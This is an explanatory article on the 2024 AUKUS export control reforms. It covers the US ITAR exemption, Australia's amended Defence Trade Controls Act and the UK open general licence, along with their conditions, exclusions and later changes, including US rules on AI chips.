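# AUKUS export control reforms and the UK open general licence for Australia and the United States

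## Why the three countries changed their export laws together

The AUKUS export control reforms, which Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States made in 2024, allow approved organisations in the three countries to trade much military and dual-use technology (technology with both civilian and military uses) without applying for a licence each time. The United States wrote an exemption into its arms export regulations, the UK issued an open general licence, which is a standing permission with fixed conditions, and Australia amended its Defence Trade Controls Act. The changes depend on one another because the US Congress offered the American exemption only to partners that had export controls the US government judged comparable to its own and that gave the United States a similar exemption.

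The three governments announced AUKUS on 15 September 2021 as a security partnership with two parts. Pillar I is to provide Australia with nuclear-powered submarines. Pillar II is the joint development of other advanced military technology, and Congress lists eight lines of work under it: undersea capabilities, quantum technologies, artificial intelligence and autonomy, cyber, hypersonic and counter-hypersonic weapons, electronic warfare, innovation, and information sharing. Different US laws govern the submarine programme, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Arms Transfer Restrictions and AUKUS Cooperation* (2026). The export reforms therefore matter mostly for Pillar II, where engineers need to exchange designs, software and advice, often long before there is a product to ship.

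### What an export licence controls

An export licence is a government's permission to send a controlled item to a named recipient abroad. In the United States, the President designates the military items that need one, which make up the Munitions List. *Control of arms exports and imports*, a section of the U.S. Code, prohibits exporting a listed item without a licence unless regulations provide otherwise. Officials deciding on an application must consider, among other things, whether the export would contribute to an arms race or support terrorism. The State Department runs this system through the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The Commerce Department controls dual-use and less sensitive military items through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

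In law, an "export" can be information or technical help as well as a physical object. The U.S. Department of State's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2024), the notice that introduced the AUKUS exemption, confirms that technical data counts as a defence article under ITAR. A drawing can therefore need a licence just as a missile part does. A foreign weapons programme may gain more from a design than from one finished unit. Australian law is similar, and *DTCA a new AUKUS normal*, by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, warns that emailing plans can amount to a "supply". Technical help can also count, so an engineer who shows a foreign customer how to repair a military radar may need a permit even if no object or document changes hands.

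American controls also continue to apply to an item after delivery. A recipient needs US approval to re-export it, or send it on to another country. Without this rule, a trusted buyer could resell the item to anyone. Among close allies, however, the rule produces odd results. Before the reforms, a British firm with an American sensor would normally have needed further US approval before an Australian partner could test it, even if the sensor was by then one component of a British design.

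### The treaties that came before

The United States had already tried once to reduce export paperwork for the United Kingdom and Australia. In 2007 it signed a Defense Trade Cooperation Treaty with each country, and the treaties came into force in 2012 and 2013. The U.S. *Senate Treaty Document 110-7* explains that the British treaty allows exporters to send certain items without a licence to an "Approved Community" of vetted government and company sites. Members of this community may then transfer the items among themselves without case-by-case review.

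The treaties look much like the 2024 arrangement on paper, but they disappointed in practice. A 2017 Heritage Foundation paper, *How to Expand Defense Trade Cooperation Between the U.S., the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada*, described them as a well-intentioned effort that had not worked. The United States Studies Centre, a research institute in Sydney, counts AUKUS as at least the third attempt at the same reform. It followed the treaties and a 2015 decision to add Australia and the UK to the US National Technology and Industrial Base, a legal grouping of defence suppliers.

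The treaties' terms largely explain why companies made so little use of them. Congress excluded whole classes of technology, including large rockets and drones, rocket motors, biological agents and nuclear weapons design. For the British treaty, it also excluded anything on the Munitions List that the UK did not itself control. According to the Congressional Research Service, coverage then shrank because the Obama administration moved many items from State Department to Commerce Department control, where the treaties did not apply. Even for covered items, UK Government guidance, *United Kingdom / United States of America Defense Trade Cooperation Treaty* (2020), limits use of the treaty to those destined for certain government uses.

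The U.S. Department of State also required exporters to mark items as "Restricted USML" and keep prescribed records, and some shipments needed advance notice to Congress. *Navigating the Special U.S.-U.K. Trade Relationship*, by the Export Compliance Training Institute, which sells seminars on the exemption, calls it enticing but hard to navigate. A company that already knew how to obtain ordinary licences had little reason to learn a second system for part of its trade.

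Canada is a closer precedent for what Congress did next. Canadian buyers have long had their own exemption from ITAR licensing. In April 1999 the State Department narrowed it, citing unauthorised exports and re-exports. Canada agreed that October to tighten its controls, and the department widened the exemption again in 2001, after Canada had done so.

### The offer Congress made

Congress offered Australia and the UK a similar exchange in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2024, enacted on 22 December 2023. Section 1343 (archived by AGORA in *FY2024 NDAA, Title XIII, Subtitle B*, 2023) added section 38(l) to the Arms Export Control Act, the statute that authorizes ITAR. The President could already exempt a country from licensing, but generally only after concluding a binding bilateral agreement with it. Section 38(l) removed the need for an agreement but kept most of the conditions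 that one had to contain.

The President had 120 days to tell two congressional committees whether either country met the test. It required, in the wording of the U.S. Code, "a system of export controls comparable to those of the United States", for US-origin defence articles and services and for military training. Seven elements define "comparable":

- conditions on handling US-origin items, including prior written US approval before any re-export to a third country;
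- binding commitments from end users on use and onward transfer, with enough documentation to enforce them;
- a watchlist procedure, and full cooperation with US law enforcement, including background information on foreign businesses and their employees;
- a control list that covers everything the exemption would let through;
- controls on technology in intangible form, such as a phone call or an electronic file;
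- appropriate controls on unclassified defence information that goes to foreign nationals;
- export control offences and penalties.

Congress left out two elements of the older list, one on arms brokering and the other on joint efforts to stop third countries acquiring defence items. It also required the partner to have implemented a comparable exemption from its own controls for the United States.

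Once the President certified a country, the exemption had to follow immediately. It does not cover items that the three countries exclude, technologies that Congress had kept out of the treaties, or organisations that the governments have not approved. If a country did not qualify, the President had to reassess it at least every 120 days and tell Congress what was missing. The President may suspend the exemption if a partner's controls are no longer comparable and vital US interests require it, or if the partner withdraws its own exemption. The exemption lapses after 15 years unless the Secretary of State renews it for another five. For goods outside the exemption, section 1344 required a faster licensing process, which also applies to Canada.

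The United States set this test, and Australia had not wanted it. According to the United States Studies Centre's *AUKUS assessing defence trade control reforms in Australia and the United States*, Australia and its supporters in Congress argued that Australian controls were already comparable. Those who wanted further reform prevailed, and the partners never developed a joint AUKUS standard. The centre adds that many in Australia worry that the country has copied well-known problems of ITAR along with its protections.

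The offer also covered only commercial sales, so it was narrower than talk of licence-free trade implies. ITAR does not cover sales between governments, and Assistant Secretary of State Jessica Lewis testified in May 2023 that the "vast majority" of US-Australian defence trade consisted of such sales.

### Australia's new permissions and new offences

The American test shaped much of Australia's *Defence Trade Controls Amendment Act 2024*, which received royal assent on 8 April 2024. The Act applies to items on the Defence and Strategic Goods List (DSGL), which covers munitions in Part 1 and dual-use items in Part 2.

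The Act's new section 5C allows some supplies without a licence through its definition of a "relevant supply". The main supply offences cover only relevant supplies, and a supply to the UK or the United States is not one if it meets conditions on recipient, place and item. The recipient must be a citizen, permanent resident, company or public authority of Australia, the UK or the United States. The supply must go to, or take place in, one of the three countries. The item must not be on Australia's excluded technology list or belong to the Australian Military Sales Program, a category that the minister designates. Regulations may add requirements. For technical services, the Act extends the same treatment to Canada and New Zealand. The Australian Government (2024) registered the explanatory statement for its excluded list on 30 August, two days before the regime began.

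Australia's Department of Defence told a Senate committee that it assessed more than 3,000 export applications a year, and that almost a third of them, about 900, would no longer be needed because they concerned the UK or the United States. That figure is best treated as an upper limit, since excluded items still need a permit. The department, which sponsored the bill, also forecast that the reforms would be worth A$614 million over ten years. Exporters who no longer need a permit must generally still keep records of the technology they send.

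The Act loosened controls on exports to the United Kingdom and the United States but closed gaps in the controls for everyone else. Section 10A makes it an offence to supply DSGL technology to a foreign person inside Australia without a permit. Herbert Smith Freehills (2024), a law firm, calls this the "deemed export" offence. A conversation in a Sydney laboratory can therefore have the same legal effect as a shipment abroad. The term "foreign person" excludes Australian citizens and permanent residents.

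Section 10B gives Australia a control similar to the American one on re-exports. It applies to munitions, other than firearms, and to dual-use items on the "Sensitive" and "Very Sensitive" parts of the list. If such an item needed permission to leave Australia, anyone who obtained it through that export commits an offence by passing it on outside Australia without a permit. Section 10C deals with know-how and covers Australians who, while abroad, help foreign persons with military items. Each offence carries up to ten years in prison, a fine of 2,500 penalty units (a penalty unit is a fixed sum used to set fines in Australian law), or both.

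How far the offences reach into ordinary work depends on a long list of exceptions. Some apply to all three:

- supplies or services to holders of recognised security clearances from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK or the United States, unless the item is an excluded one;
- the official duties of defence personnel, police and certain other public servants, with the same limit;
- activities within the 2007 treaty with the United States.

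Other exceptions apply to only one offence. Technology supplied within Australia to nationals of a country on the minister's Foreign Country List needs no permit unless Australia has excluded it. Section 10B does not cover items whose original export permit predates the section, or items that have been returned to their original producer. Section 10C allows routine maintenance of lawfully supplied equipment if the work does not improve the equipment's performance.

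The Act commenced on 1 September 2024, but Parliament delayed the new offences for six months, until 1 March 2025, according to the industry association Ai Group. The delay also applied to the change that exempted technology transfers to the UK and the United States from the older offence of sending technology out of Australia. The Australian Government (2024) filled that gap with a regulation that created a six-month exception, so exporters benefited from the reform for six months before they faced the new penalties.

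### The objections of universities

At a university, a "foreign person inside Australia" is often a doctoral student or a colleague. In January 2024, Australia's two science and engineering academies urged Parliament, in ATSE's *Joint submission to the inquiry into the Defence Trade Controls Amendment Bill* (2024), not to proceed with the bill without proper debate and a clear exemption for fundamental research.

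The *Key issues* chapter of the Senate committee's March 2024 report collects the objections to the bill. The University of Melbourne said a South Korean researcher would be harder to work with in Melbourne than in the United States or the UK, so the bill might push foreign talent away. Professor Ian Chubb accepted that the bill could reduce red tape with American and British colleagues but said it made it harder to work with long-term collaborators elsewhere. The Australian Greens' *Greens dissenting report* made the same complaint. The Queensland University of Technology pointed out that the bill limited fundamental research to science and engineering, which would leave out linguists who work on large language models.

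Defence replied that it did not intend to stop foreign students or academics from working with Australian institutions, and agreed to review the Foreign Country List. Witnesses from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute thought some academics had misread the bill and were not subject to its stricter parts. The committee wanted the research definition in the Act so that a minister could not change it by regulation, and recommended a parliamentary review within three years. With the American deadline of 20 April in mind, it reported early and recommended passing the bill without delay.

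Parliament did write the definition into the Act, but left out the limit to science and engineering. Fundamental research now means basic or applied research that is free of disclosure restrictions for security or defence purposes and whose results the researchers intend to publish or would ordinarily share broadly. The Australian Academy of Science said in *Science protected in Defence exports law passed by parliament* that the final law struck a better balance.

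The exemption for fundamental research was a real but limited concession. It applies to technology, and the Act's definition has no equivalent wording for software. Joint defence research under Pillar II will often carry restrictions that take it outside the exemption. The definition also did not settle the Melbourne complaint, because controlled work that is not fundamental research still needs a permit, or another exception, when it involves a colleague from an unlisted country.

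### From April to September 2024

The UK moved first, amending its export control regulations in December 2023 to cover certain categories of sensitive information (Harris, 2024, *When will AUKUS allies receive US export control exemptions?*). That change is most relevant to the parts of the American test that deal with intangible technology and unclassified information. The UK planned an open general licence to meet the demand for reciprocity.

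In April 2024 the State Department updated Congress on both countries but certified neither. Senator James Risch, the senior Republican on the Foreign Relations Committee, called the decision "deeply misguided" and said it delayed AUKUS. The department answered that the partners wanted to consult industry before the exemptions took effect. It also had a legal reason for caution, because certification depended on whether a country *had implemented* comparable controls and an exemption. At the deadline, Australia's Act was less than two weeks old and not yet in force, and the UK had not even published a draft of its licence.

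The Commerce Department, which did not have to wait for certification, eased its EAR licensing rules in April, as Friedman, McAllister and colleagues (2024) describe in *Major Export Controls Revisions and the AUKUS Trilateral Security Partnership*. On 1 May all three governments released their planned exemptions, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Defence Trade Controls Amendment Act 2024 and Defence Trade Legislation Amendment Regulations* (2024). The State Department proposed its ITAR rule that day, and the UK Government's *Notice to exporters 2024/09* (2024) invited comments on a draft licence that exporters could not yet use.

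On 15 August 2024, three days before the next reporting deadline, the State Department informed Congress that Australia and the UK both met the test. Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, welcomed the certification in *Chairman McCaul on Admin's Long Overdue Certification of ITAR Exemptions to AUKUS* (2024). The UK published its final licence on 16 August, according to the UK Government's *AUKUS statement* (2024). The State Department issued an interim final rule on 20 August and accepted comments on it until 18 November. Two earlier commenters had opposed the exemption outright because they feared unsecured trade in munitions. The department replied that the exemption's terms and the partners' shared security standards would protect the technology. The American exemption and Australia's licence-free provisions both came into force on 1 September 2024.

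## How the US exemption works

The US exemption is section 126.7 of ITAR, which the U.S. Department of State published in its final form on 30 December 2025. It lets approved parties in the three countries send each other defence articles, provide defence services (technical help with military items) and broker such deals without a licence. It covers both classified and unclassified items. Exporters do not apply to use it for each shipment. They check the conditions themselves, keep the records and are liable for any mistakes.

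The rest of ITAR still applies. A commenter on the 2024 draft argued that the U.S. Department of State had no power under the new law to impose requirements on re-exports. The department disagreed. It concluded that Congress had removed only the need to obtain a licence or written approval beforehand, and had left in place the rules on registration, record-keeping, re-export and penalties.

### Territory and parties

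The activity must be to or within the physical territory of Australia, the UK or the United States. A company can use the exemption to ship a radar part from Texas to Adelaide, or from Adelaide to Bristol, but not to an Australian unit on exercise in the Philippines. The Office of Rep. Young Kim objected in *AUKUS Reform for Military Optimization and Review Act*, a summary of a proposed law, that the limit restricts the use of equipment in overseas territories and at the partners' bases abroad.

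Everyone in the transaction must also qualify, including any broker. The eligible parties are:

- US persons, including companies, that have registered with the State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls and remain eligible for licences;
- national government departments and agencies of the three countries;
- Australian and UK authorised users on the directorate's online list.

One ineligible party disqualifies the whole transaction. An Australian contractor on the list needs a licence or some other exemption to pass an American drawing to an unlisted local machine shop. The benefit to a large defence company therefore depends partly on how many of its small suppliers have enrolled.

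### The excluded technology list

The item must not appear on the US excluded technology list. Some entries carry out exclusions that Congress wrote into the law, and others reflect the executive branch's own judgement about sensitive technology. Among other things, the list keeps out:

- many items that fall under the Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement among supplier countries, including parts for rockets and missiles;
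- certain acoustic systems for detecting and tracking vessels underwater;
- classified countermeasures, intelligence electronics and cryptographic systems;
- some anti-tamper technology, which protects equipment against reverse engineering;
- manufacturing know-how and design methods for crewed submarines, and classified ways of making uncrewed underwater vessels harder to detect.

Pillar II's work on undersea capabilities, hypersonic weapons and electronic warfare is therefore more likely to need licences than its other work. One company objected that the submarine entry would disrupt both pillars of AUKUS. The U.S. Department of State replied that it still needed to review such transfers to protect critical technologies.

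The U.S. Department of State changed the list considerably between the May 2024 proposal and the August 2024 rule. It dropped the entry on source code, which would have complicated any joint software project, and removed flight control systems for drones from the missile entry. It also added some classified electronic intelligence equipment, because technology for using US National Security Agency data in that equipment needs case-by-case review. The December 2025 rule left the list unchanged, and the department has promised to review the list every year for the first five years.

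An exclusion can apply even when no American product or data leaves the United States. A commenter described an American company that advises Australia's Department of Defence on a classified intelligence system, using only Australian information. The US Department of State confirmed that the exemption does not cover such classified services, since the US government also wants to control the use of American expertise. It added that advice does not become classified merely because the adviser used classified information.

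### Value limits, manufacturing and notice

The exemption does not cover the largest deals. As the Congressional Research Service explains in *Arms Sales* (2026), US law requires the President to notify Congress before major arms sales go ahead. Section 126.7 uses the notification thresholds for commercial exports to limit the exemption. For Australia and for NATO members such as the UK, the thresholds are $25 million for major defence equipment (broadly, important military items that were expensive to develop or produce) and $100 million for defence articles and services generally. These figures appear in a June 2026 copy of the regulations on FindLaw and a February 2026 copy on CustomsMobile. For most other countries, the thresholds are $14 million and $50 million.

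The thresholds refer to the value of a contract, but the U.S. Department of State tells exporters to calculate the value by shipment. A programme worth more than $100 million in total may therefore still use the exemption if each shipment stays below the limit.

The exemption also does not cover manufacturing significant military equipment outside the United States. ITAR uses that term for items with substantial military utility, such as combat aircraft and missiles. According to the regulation on CustomsMobile, an agreement to make them abroad requires notice to Congress whatever its value, and for Australia and NATO members the department must normally wait at least 15 days before approving it. This restriction may matter more to Pillar II than the dollar limits do. Engineers can share a good deal of research under the exemption, but they need a licence if the work leads to an Australian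 or British production line for a weapon in this class.

Some members of Congress want to relax these limits. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee reported a bill to end the notification requirement for manufacturing and technical assistance agreements with Australia and the UK that involve only items the exemption covers. The House passed a bill to clarify how notification applies to the exemption.

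The last condition is that the sender must include the standard destination control statement, which notifies the recipient that the item is under US control and that passing it on requires authorisation. The exemption has no special marking rules, unlike the 2007 treaties. The department also waived the certificate in which foreign recipients of sensitive items promise not to pass them on, because authorised users make that promise when they enrol.

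### An example that ends in Japan

Suppose a registered American company has unclassified drawings for a military vehicle radio. The radio is not on the excluded list and is not significant military equipment, and the drawings are worth far less than the value limits. The company can send them, with the required notice, to an Australian authorised user without an ITAR licence.

The Australian company improves the design and sends it to a British authorised user. The exemption covers this re-export on the same conditions, but the company must still comply with Australian export law.

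The British company then builds the radios. They are subject to US re-export rules even if every part comes from Britain, because the US Department of State applies those rules to anything that authorised users make from technical data exported under the exemption. The company can sell the radios to the British Ministry of Defence or back to an authorised user in Australia without a US licence.

The exemption does not cover a sale of the radios to a Japanese customer, because Japan is outside the permitted territory and a Japanese buyer cannot become an authorised user. The British company needs a State Department licence or another exemption for the sale, and it may need a British licence as well. The original exporter, the manufacturer or the recipient can apply for the State Department licence. Because the British company accepted the drawings, the United States can block its later sales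 of the radios outside the three countries.

That step could become easier. On 3 December 2026 Fleet White, the assistant secretary of state for political-military affairs, said the administration hoped to move soon on an ITAR "general license" that would approve some transfers to trusted allies in advance (Brunnstrom 2026, *US hopes to move soon on defense licensing mechanism for partners*). The State Department was still considering how to formalise the idea.

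### Enrolment and security

American companies do not enrol as authorised users because their existing registration is enough. It also covers the US subsidiaries and affiliates they named on the registration form. Australian and British companies must first sign the Authorised User Terms and Conditions, which set out compliance duties that come from agreements between the governments. Signing completes the enrolment package and starts a review by the company's own government, which is part of a joint vetting process with the United States. Companies that pass go on the directorate's list. State, territorial and local government bodies must also enrol, but national departments need not.

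Companies complained that enrolment was slow, burdensome and inconsistent between countries. The U.S. Department of State replied that it had simplified the terms, for example by adopting its standard destination statement and its existing rules on disclosing violations. Exporters must still check the list of authorised users themselves for removals. One commenter asked for a public notice whenever a user loses its status, but the department referred back to the list. Another asked for a link to companies' own screening software, and the department is now exploring upgrades.

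Each country's security rules continue to apply under the exemption. American companies that handle classified material must follow the National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual. Australian users must follow the Protective Security Policy Framework, and British users must follow the government security standard GovS 007. Exporters of cryptographic equipment may still need National Security Agency certification.

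A related provision, section 126.18(e), covers employees who hold Australian or British citizenship and another nationality. Eligible employers can give these employees access to classified defence articles if the employees have a clearance from one of the three countries at a level equivalent to US SECRET or higher. Without it, a company could be eligible to receive an item that some of its cleared engineers could not use.

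### Support for forces deployed abroad

Several commenters wanted the exemption to cover the three countries' forces when they operate overseas. The U.S. Department of State said the statute did not allow that, but in December 2025 it added a second, narrower exemption to section 126.7. The new exemption allows eligible parties to re-export or retransfer defence articles to support any of the three armed forces on site, and to bring the articles back afterwards. A contractor can use it only if it is under contract to the forces and is embedded with them or operates alongside them. The excluded list, the value and manufacturing limits and the notice requirement also apply.

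Under the new exemption, a British contractor could, for example, move an American-made spare part from the UK to a repair team working beside British troops in Estonia. The exemption does not cover defence services or a first export from the United States, because the part must already have left under "a license or other approval". It is also of little help for joint trials in international waters, which commenters had raised in 2024, unless a trial counts as on-site support to the armed forces.

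### Requests that the State Department refused

The U.S. Department of State rejected many requests because, it said, Congress had already decided the matter. Companies asked it to drop the value and manufacturing limits, but it replied that the law required them. When they asked it to include Canada in the arrangement, it said the law did not. They also asked for shorter licence deadlines, and it replied that these were set by law.

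Other refusals were policy choices, which the department could change without new legislation. One company asked it to limit the missile entry to what the statute requires. Officials declined because exporters would then have to decide whether a component was "for use in rocket systems", and nobody would check that decision before the item left the country. This is a reasonable worry about an exemption that relies on self-assessment, but the refusal means that some harmless items will still need licences.

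The department also refused to create an open general licence for sending unclassified items on to NATO and other allies, saying that the reforms concerned trade among the three partners. The general licence that White described in December 2026 suggests that the administration has since become more open to the idea. When asked to match the three countries' excluded lists, the department said it would keep working with its partners but that the lists could never align perfectly because the underlying control lists differ. An item may therefore be exempt in one direction and need a licence in the other.

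### Faster licences for everything else

An American exporter that cannot use an exemption can apply for an expedited licence. Under section 126.15 of ITAR, the U.S. Department of State should decide within 30 days if the export relates to a government-to-government agreement and within 45 days otherwise. The department added the words "to the extent practicable", which are also in the statute, so these limits are closer to targets than guarantees. The recipient can be anyone in Australia, the UK or Canada and does not have to be an authorised user.

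For the first year or so, the department expedited every export application for Australia and the UK. It now reserves the faster process for exports that no exemption covers. A cautious company may still apply for a licence it does not need, but it can no longer expect priority. Re-exports do not qualify for the faster process, so the British radio maker in the example would have to wait the ordinary time for permission to sell to Japan.

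One commenter feared that officials would reject applications or return them unprocessed to meet the deadlines. The U.S. Department of State said it had no such policy and that it gives returned applications a second review.

### Dual-use technology and the Commerce Department

Section 126.7 applies only to items that ITAR controls. Most commercial AI, quantum and cyber technology falls under the EAR instead. Which regime applies depends on the item, not on whether the customer is military. A general-purpose AI model is still a dual-use item when a defence ministry buys it, while software written for a missile's guidance system is on the Munitions List. A single project can involve both regimes. American engineers who help an Australian team build a commercial model into a listed weapon may be providing a defence service under ITAR, even though the EAR governs the model.

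The Commerce Department's April 2024 rule removed most of the licence requirements that had applied to Australia and the UK under the EAR, and gave the two countries nearly the same treatment as Canada. The change covered many dual-use items and the less sensitive military items on the Commerce list. The department expected it to eliminate more than 1,800 licences a year, for trade worth over $7.5 billion, though much of that trade would presumably have gone ahead with a licence anyway.

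The Commerce rule is simpler to use than the ITAR exemption. It has no value ceiling and no list of authorised users, so a university or a small software company can use it without enrolling. Exporters must still check for prohibited buyers and end uses, and the EAR can restrict re-export to a third country.

A separate Commerce rule put worldwide controls on quantum computers and related components, software and technology, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Technologies* describes. The rule also created a licence exception, Implemented Export Controls, for countries that have adopted equivalent controls. An exporter of quantum equipment to Britain or Australia must therefore check that this exception covers the particular item.

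### AI chips and data centres

US controls on advanced AI chips have changed several times since the AUKUS reforms began. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers the EAR, published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The framework set out a worldwide licensing system for the chips and new controls on the weights of some advanced AI models (the numerical values that a model learns in training). The bureau announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework. It filed a rule formally withdrawing most of the framework on 16 November 2026, and the rule took effect three days later.

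The November rule does not require a licence simply because a chip is going to the UK or Australia. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), the rule also restores the requirements for three existing country groups, none of which includes the UK or Australia. The withdrawal also removed the export classification for model weights.

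British and Australian data centres do face one new restriction. An exporter now needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows a data centre anywhere in the world will use them to provide large amounts of computing power to certain foreign companies. These are companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the EAR's measure of chip capacity, or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Linked data centres count together. Commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use, are exempt.

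This closes a gap in the older rules. In May 2026 guidance, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed that chips destined for such companies already needed a licence wherever they were sent. But since 2009 the bureau had taken the position that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to the EAR, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A data centre in London or Sydney that was already serving such customers above the threshold has 90 days from 19 November 2026 to obtain a licence to continue, or it may "face future export restrictions".

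## How the UK open general licence works

A British company that sends its own military technology to Australia or the United States needs permission from the British government, even if American law allows the export. The UK licence, formally the Open General Licence (AUKUS Nations), gives that permission in advance. A company registers once and can then make any number of exports that meet the licence's conditions. Unlike the US exemption, the licence does not limit contract value.

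The Export Control Joint Unit (ECJU), a team of officials from the trade, foreign and defence ministries, runs the British system. The usual alternative to an open general licence is a standard individual licence, which covers a set quantity of named items for a named recipient and generally lasts two years. ECJU aims to decide 70% of applications for standard individual licences within 20 working days, but in 2025 it decided little more than half in that time, according to the UK government's *United Kingdom Strategic Export Controls Annual Report 2025* (2026).

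The current version of the UK licence dates from 8 April 2026. The notice that announced it, *NTE 2026/10* (2026) from the Export Control Joint Unit (ECJU), mentions one change, which concerns exports to armed forces. The best guide to the other terms is the version it replaced, ECJU's *Open General Licence (AUKUS Nations)* (2025), which took effect on 2 October 2025 and is now revoked.

### Registering to use the licence

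A British company must first become an authorised user by applying to the Ministry of Defence. It then registers for the licence on SPIRE, the government's online licensing system. The Department for Business and Trade checks the company's status with the Ministry of Defence before accepting the registration. The name on the registration must match the name of the authorised user, according to the department's *Open general licence (AUKUS nations) guidance note*.

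Most other British open licences are easier to obtain than the AUKUS licence, since companies can generally use them as soon as they have registered, according to the Export Control Joint Unit's *Open general export licences (OGELs)*. The vetting is therefore the AUKUS licence's main burden, but a company goes through it only once, because its registration carries over to later versions.

American and Australian authorised users that work in Britain but are based elsewhere can also register. They may use the licence only to transfer technology in intangible form. For example, an Australian design team in Bristol could email drawings to Adelaide but could not ship a prototype there. An American or Australian group can avoid this limit by exporting through a British subsidiary that has a registered UK address and is itself an authorised user.

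### Checking the recipient

The recipient must also belong to the Authorised User Community, the group of eligible organisations in the three countries. The exporter must keep a record showing that the recipient was a member at the time of the export, so a check made at the start of a long contract may be out of date by the last delivery.

The Export Control Joint Unit defines members as those that have completed an enrolment process in coordination with the US State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls. This definition does not quite fit American companies, which do not enrol separately. A British exporter dealing with one will presumably need evidence of its registration with the directorate instead.

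The licence also lets British brokers arrange sales of many military goods directly between Australia and the United States. They do not need this permission for software or technology, because the UK's ordinary brokering controls apply only to goods.

### Parts for products bound elsewhere

Items can move among the three countries even after a manufacturer has built them into something else. A British company can send a radar component to an American authorised user, which can fit it to a vehicle and sell the vehicle to Australia. But the licence does not permit exporting a component that will go into a product for a fourth country. If the American company wants the same component for vehicles it is selling to Poland, the British supplier needs a different licence to export it.

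This restriction takes effect earlier than the American one, which matters only once a company has a customer outside the three countries. The UK licence depends on the item's intended use when it leaves Britain. The wording does not make clear what a supplier should do if its customer does not yet know where the finished products will go, as can happen when one production line serves several buyers. A cautious supplier would get a separate licence. The restriction should matter little while a Pillar II project is still at the research stage, but more once the partners want to sell the result to other allies.

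### Checking the item

The licence has two schedules of items. Schedule 1 covers all the dual-use items in Annex I of the UK's dual-use regulation, except those in Annex IIg and three further entries for nuclear-related and chemical materials. Equivalent EU lists apply to exports from Northern Ireland.

Schedule 2 covers the whole UK Military List except the items in an exclusion table about 14 pages long. This table is the UK's version of the excluded technology list. The Export Control Joint Unit's *NTE 2024/18* (2024) explains that the table combines items subject to international obligations with items that one of the three governments asked to leave out.

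Some exclusions are absolute, such as those for landmines, cluster munitions, nerve agents and the American F-22 fighter. Others depend on performance. The table excludes rockets with a range of at least 300 km, for instance, and certain underwater acoustic arrays that can track vessels in real time. Others apply only to know-how. A company can export heavy body armour under the licence, but not the detailed instructions for manufacturing it. For crewed submarines, the table also excludes the reasoning behind the design and the methods for analysing it.

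Most of these exclusions apply regardless of where the technology came from. An acoustic array that a British company designs without American help falls under the same entry as one based on American data.

### Three Pillar II examples

The exclusion table does not mention artificial intelligence or quantum technology. Whether a project in these fields can use the licence depends on what the technology is for and, in some cases, on how well it works or whether the United States has classified it.

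A British company that writes navigation software for a military uncrewed aircraft with a range of 400 km would need another licence to send the software to an Australian partner, even if the software is unclassified and the aircraft stays in Britain. The table excludes uncrewed aircraft with a range of 300 km or more. A separate entry excludes software for any item the table excludes, except items excluded only when they are classified. The same software for an aircraft with a range of 250 km could qualify.

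The entry for uncrewed aircraft sets no minimum payload, so it covers light surveillance drones as well as large armed ones. The licence also applies to software on the Military List. A general-purpose vision model not designed or modified for military use would fall under the dual-use rules, if the UK controls it at all.

It is harder to tell whether the licence covers a quantum gravity sensor, which could help a submarine or aircraft navigate without satellite signals. The table excludes mobile gravimeters designed for military use in the air or at sea if they settle to a steady reading within two minutes and correct for motion with an accuracy better than 0.4 milligals, which is less than half a millionth of the Earth's gravity. An instrument that takes three minutes to settle could qualify for the licence. Another entry sets performance limits for gravity gradiometers, which measure how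 gravity changes from one point to the next.

A research team could therefore begin sharing an early prototype under the licence and have to stop when the instrument improves. The team might also be able to argue that its instrument falls outside the entry for gravimeters, which covers only "relative" ones that measure differences in gravity, whereas many quantum instruments measure its absolute strength. A developer would be wise to ask ECJU before relying on that distinction.

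In the third example, a company wants to export a classified military system for encryption or signals intelligence. The table excludes these systems only if they are "classified", which the Export Control Joint Unit uses to mean information that the US government owns, controls or helped produce, and has classified under Executive Order 13526. A joint system containing American secrets is therefore outside the licence. A system containing only British secrets could qualify, but the exporter would also need security approvals.

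The software rule is also looser for classified American intelligence systems than for the long-range aircraft. The table excludes only classified software for these intelligence systems, so unclassified software for them may still qualify.

### Quantum computers and advanced chips

In April 2024 the UK introduced new controls on quantum computers, advanced chips, cryogenic equipment and other emerging technologies. It put them in Schedule 3 of the Export Control Order 2008, which neither of the licence's schedules refers to. The October 2025 version of the licence therefore did not cover these items when it took effect, although quantum technology is one of the main subjects of Pillar II.

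New regulations changed that on 16 December 2025 by moving the controls into Annex I, which the licence covers, according to *NTE 2025/30* (2025) from the Export Control Joint Unit (ECJU). Quantum computers, for example, became entry 4A506. ECJU did not have to amend the licence, because the licence refers to Annex I as a whole. Exporters must still check that Annex IIg does not list the item they want to send. The benefit to AUKUS appears to have been incidental, since ECJU's stated aim was to align Great Britain with Northern Ireland, where EU controls apply directly.

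The gap had probably done exporters little harm. A different open licence had allowed them to send the newly controlled items to Australia and the United States from the day the controls began, according to *UK Issues General Licence for Exports of Semiconductor and Other Emerging Technologies*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

### Security approvals

A company using the UK licence still needs separate written approval to export anything marked OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE or above, or with an equivalent foreign classification. If the export directly supports a UK government defence contract, the company can apply for approval on a form called F1686, get clearance under authority from the Ministry of Defence team responsible for the contract, or rely on a letter of approval under security instructions that the partner governments have agreed for the project.

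For other classified work, the company needs an F680, the Ministry of Defence's approval to release classified equipment or information to a foreign recipient. The company may export only to the end user named in the F680. A company with a standing export licence may therefore still have to apply case by case to share a classified design. This could seriously limit Pillar II, since joint work on electronic warfare or undersea technology is likely to involve classified material.

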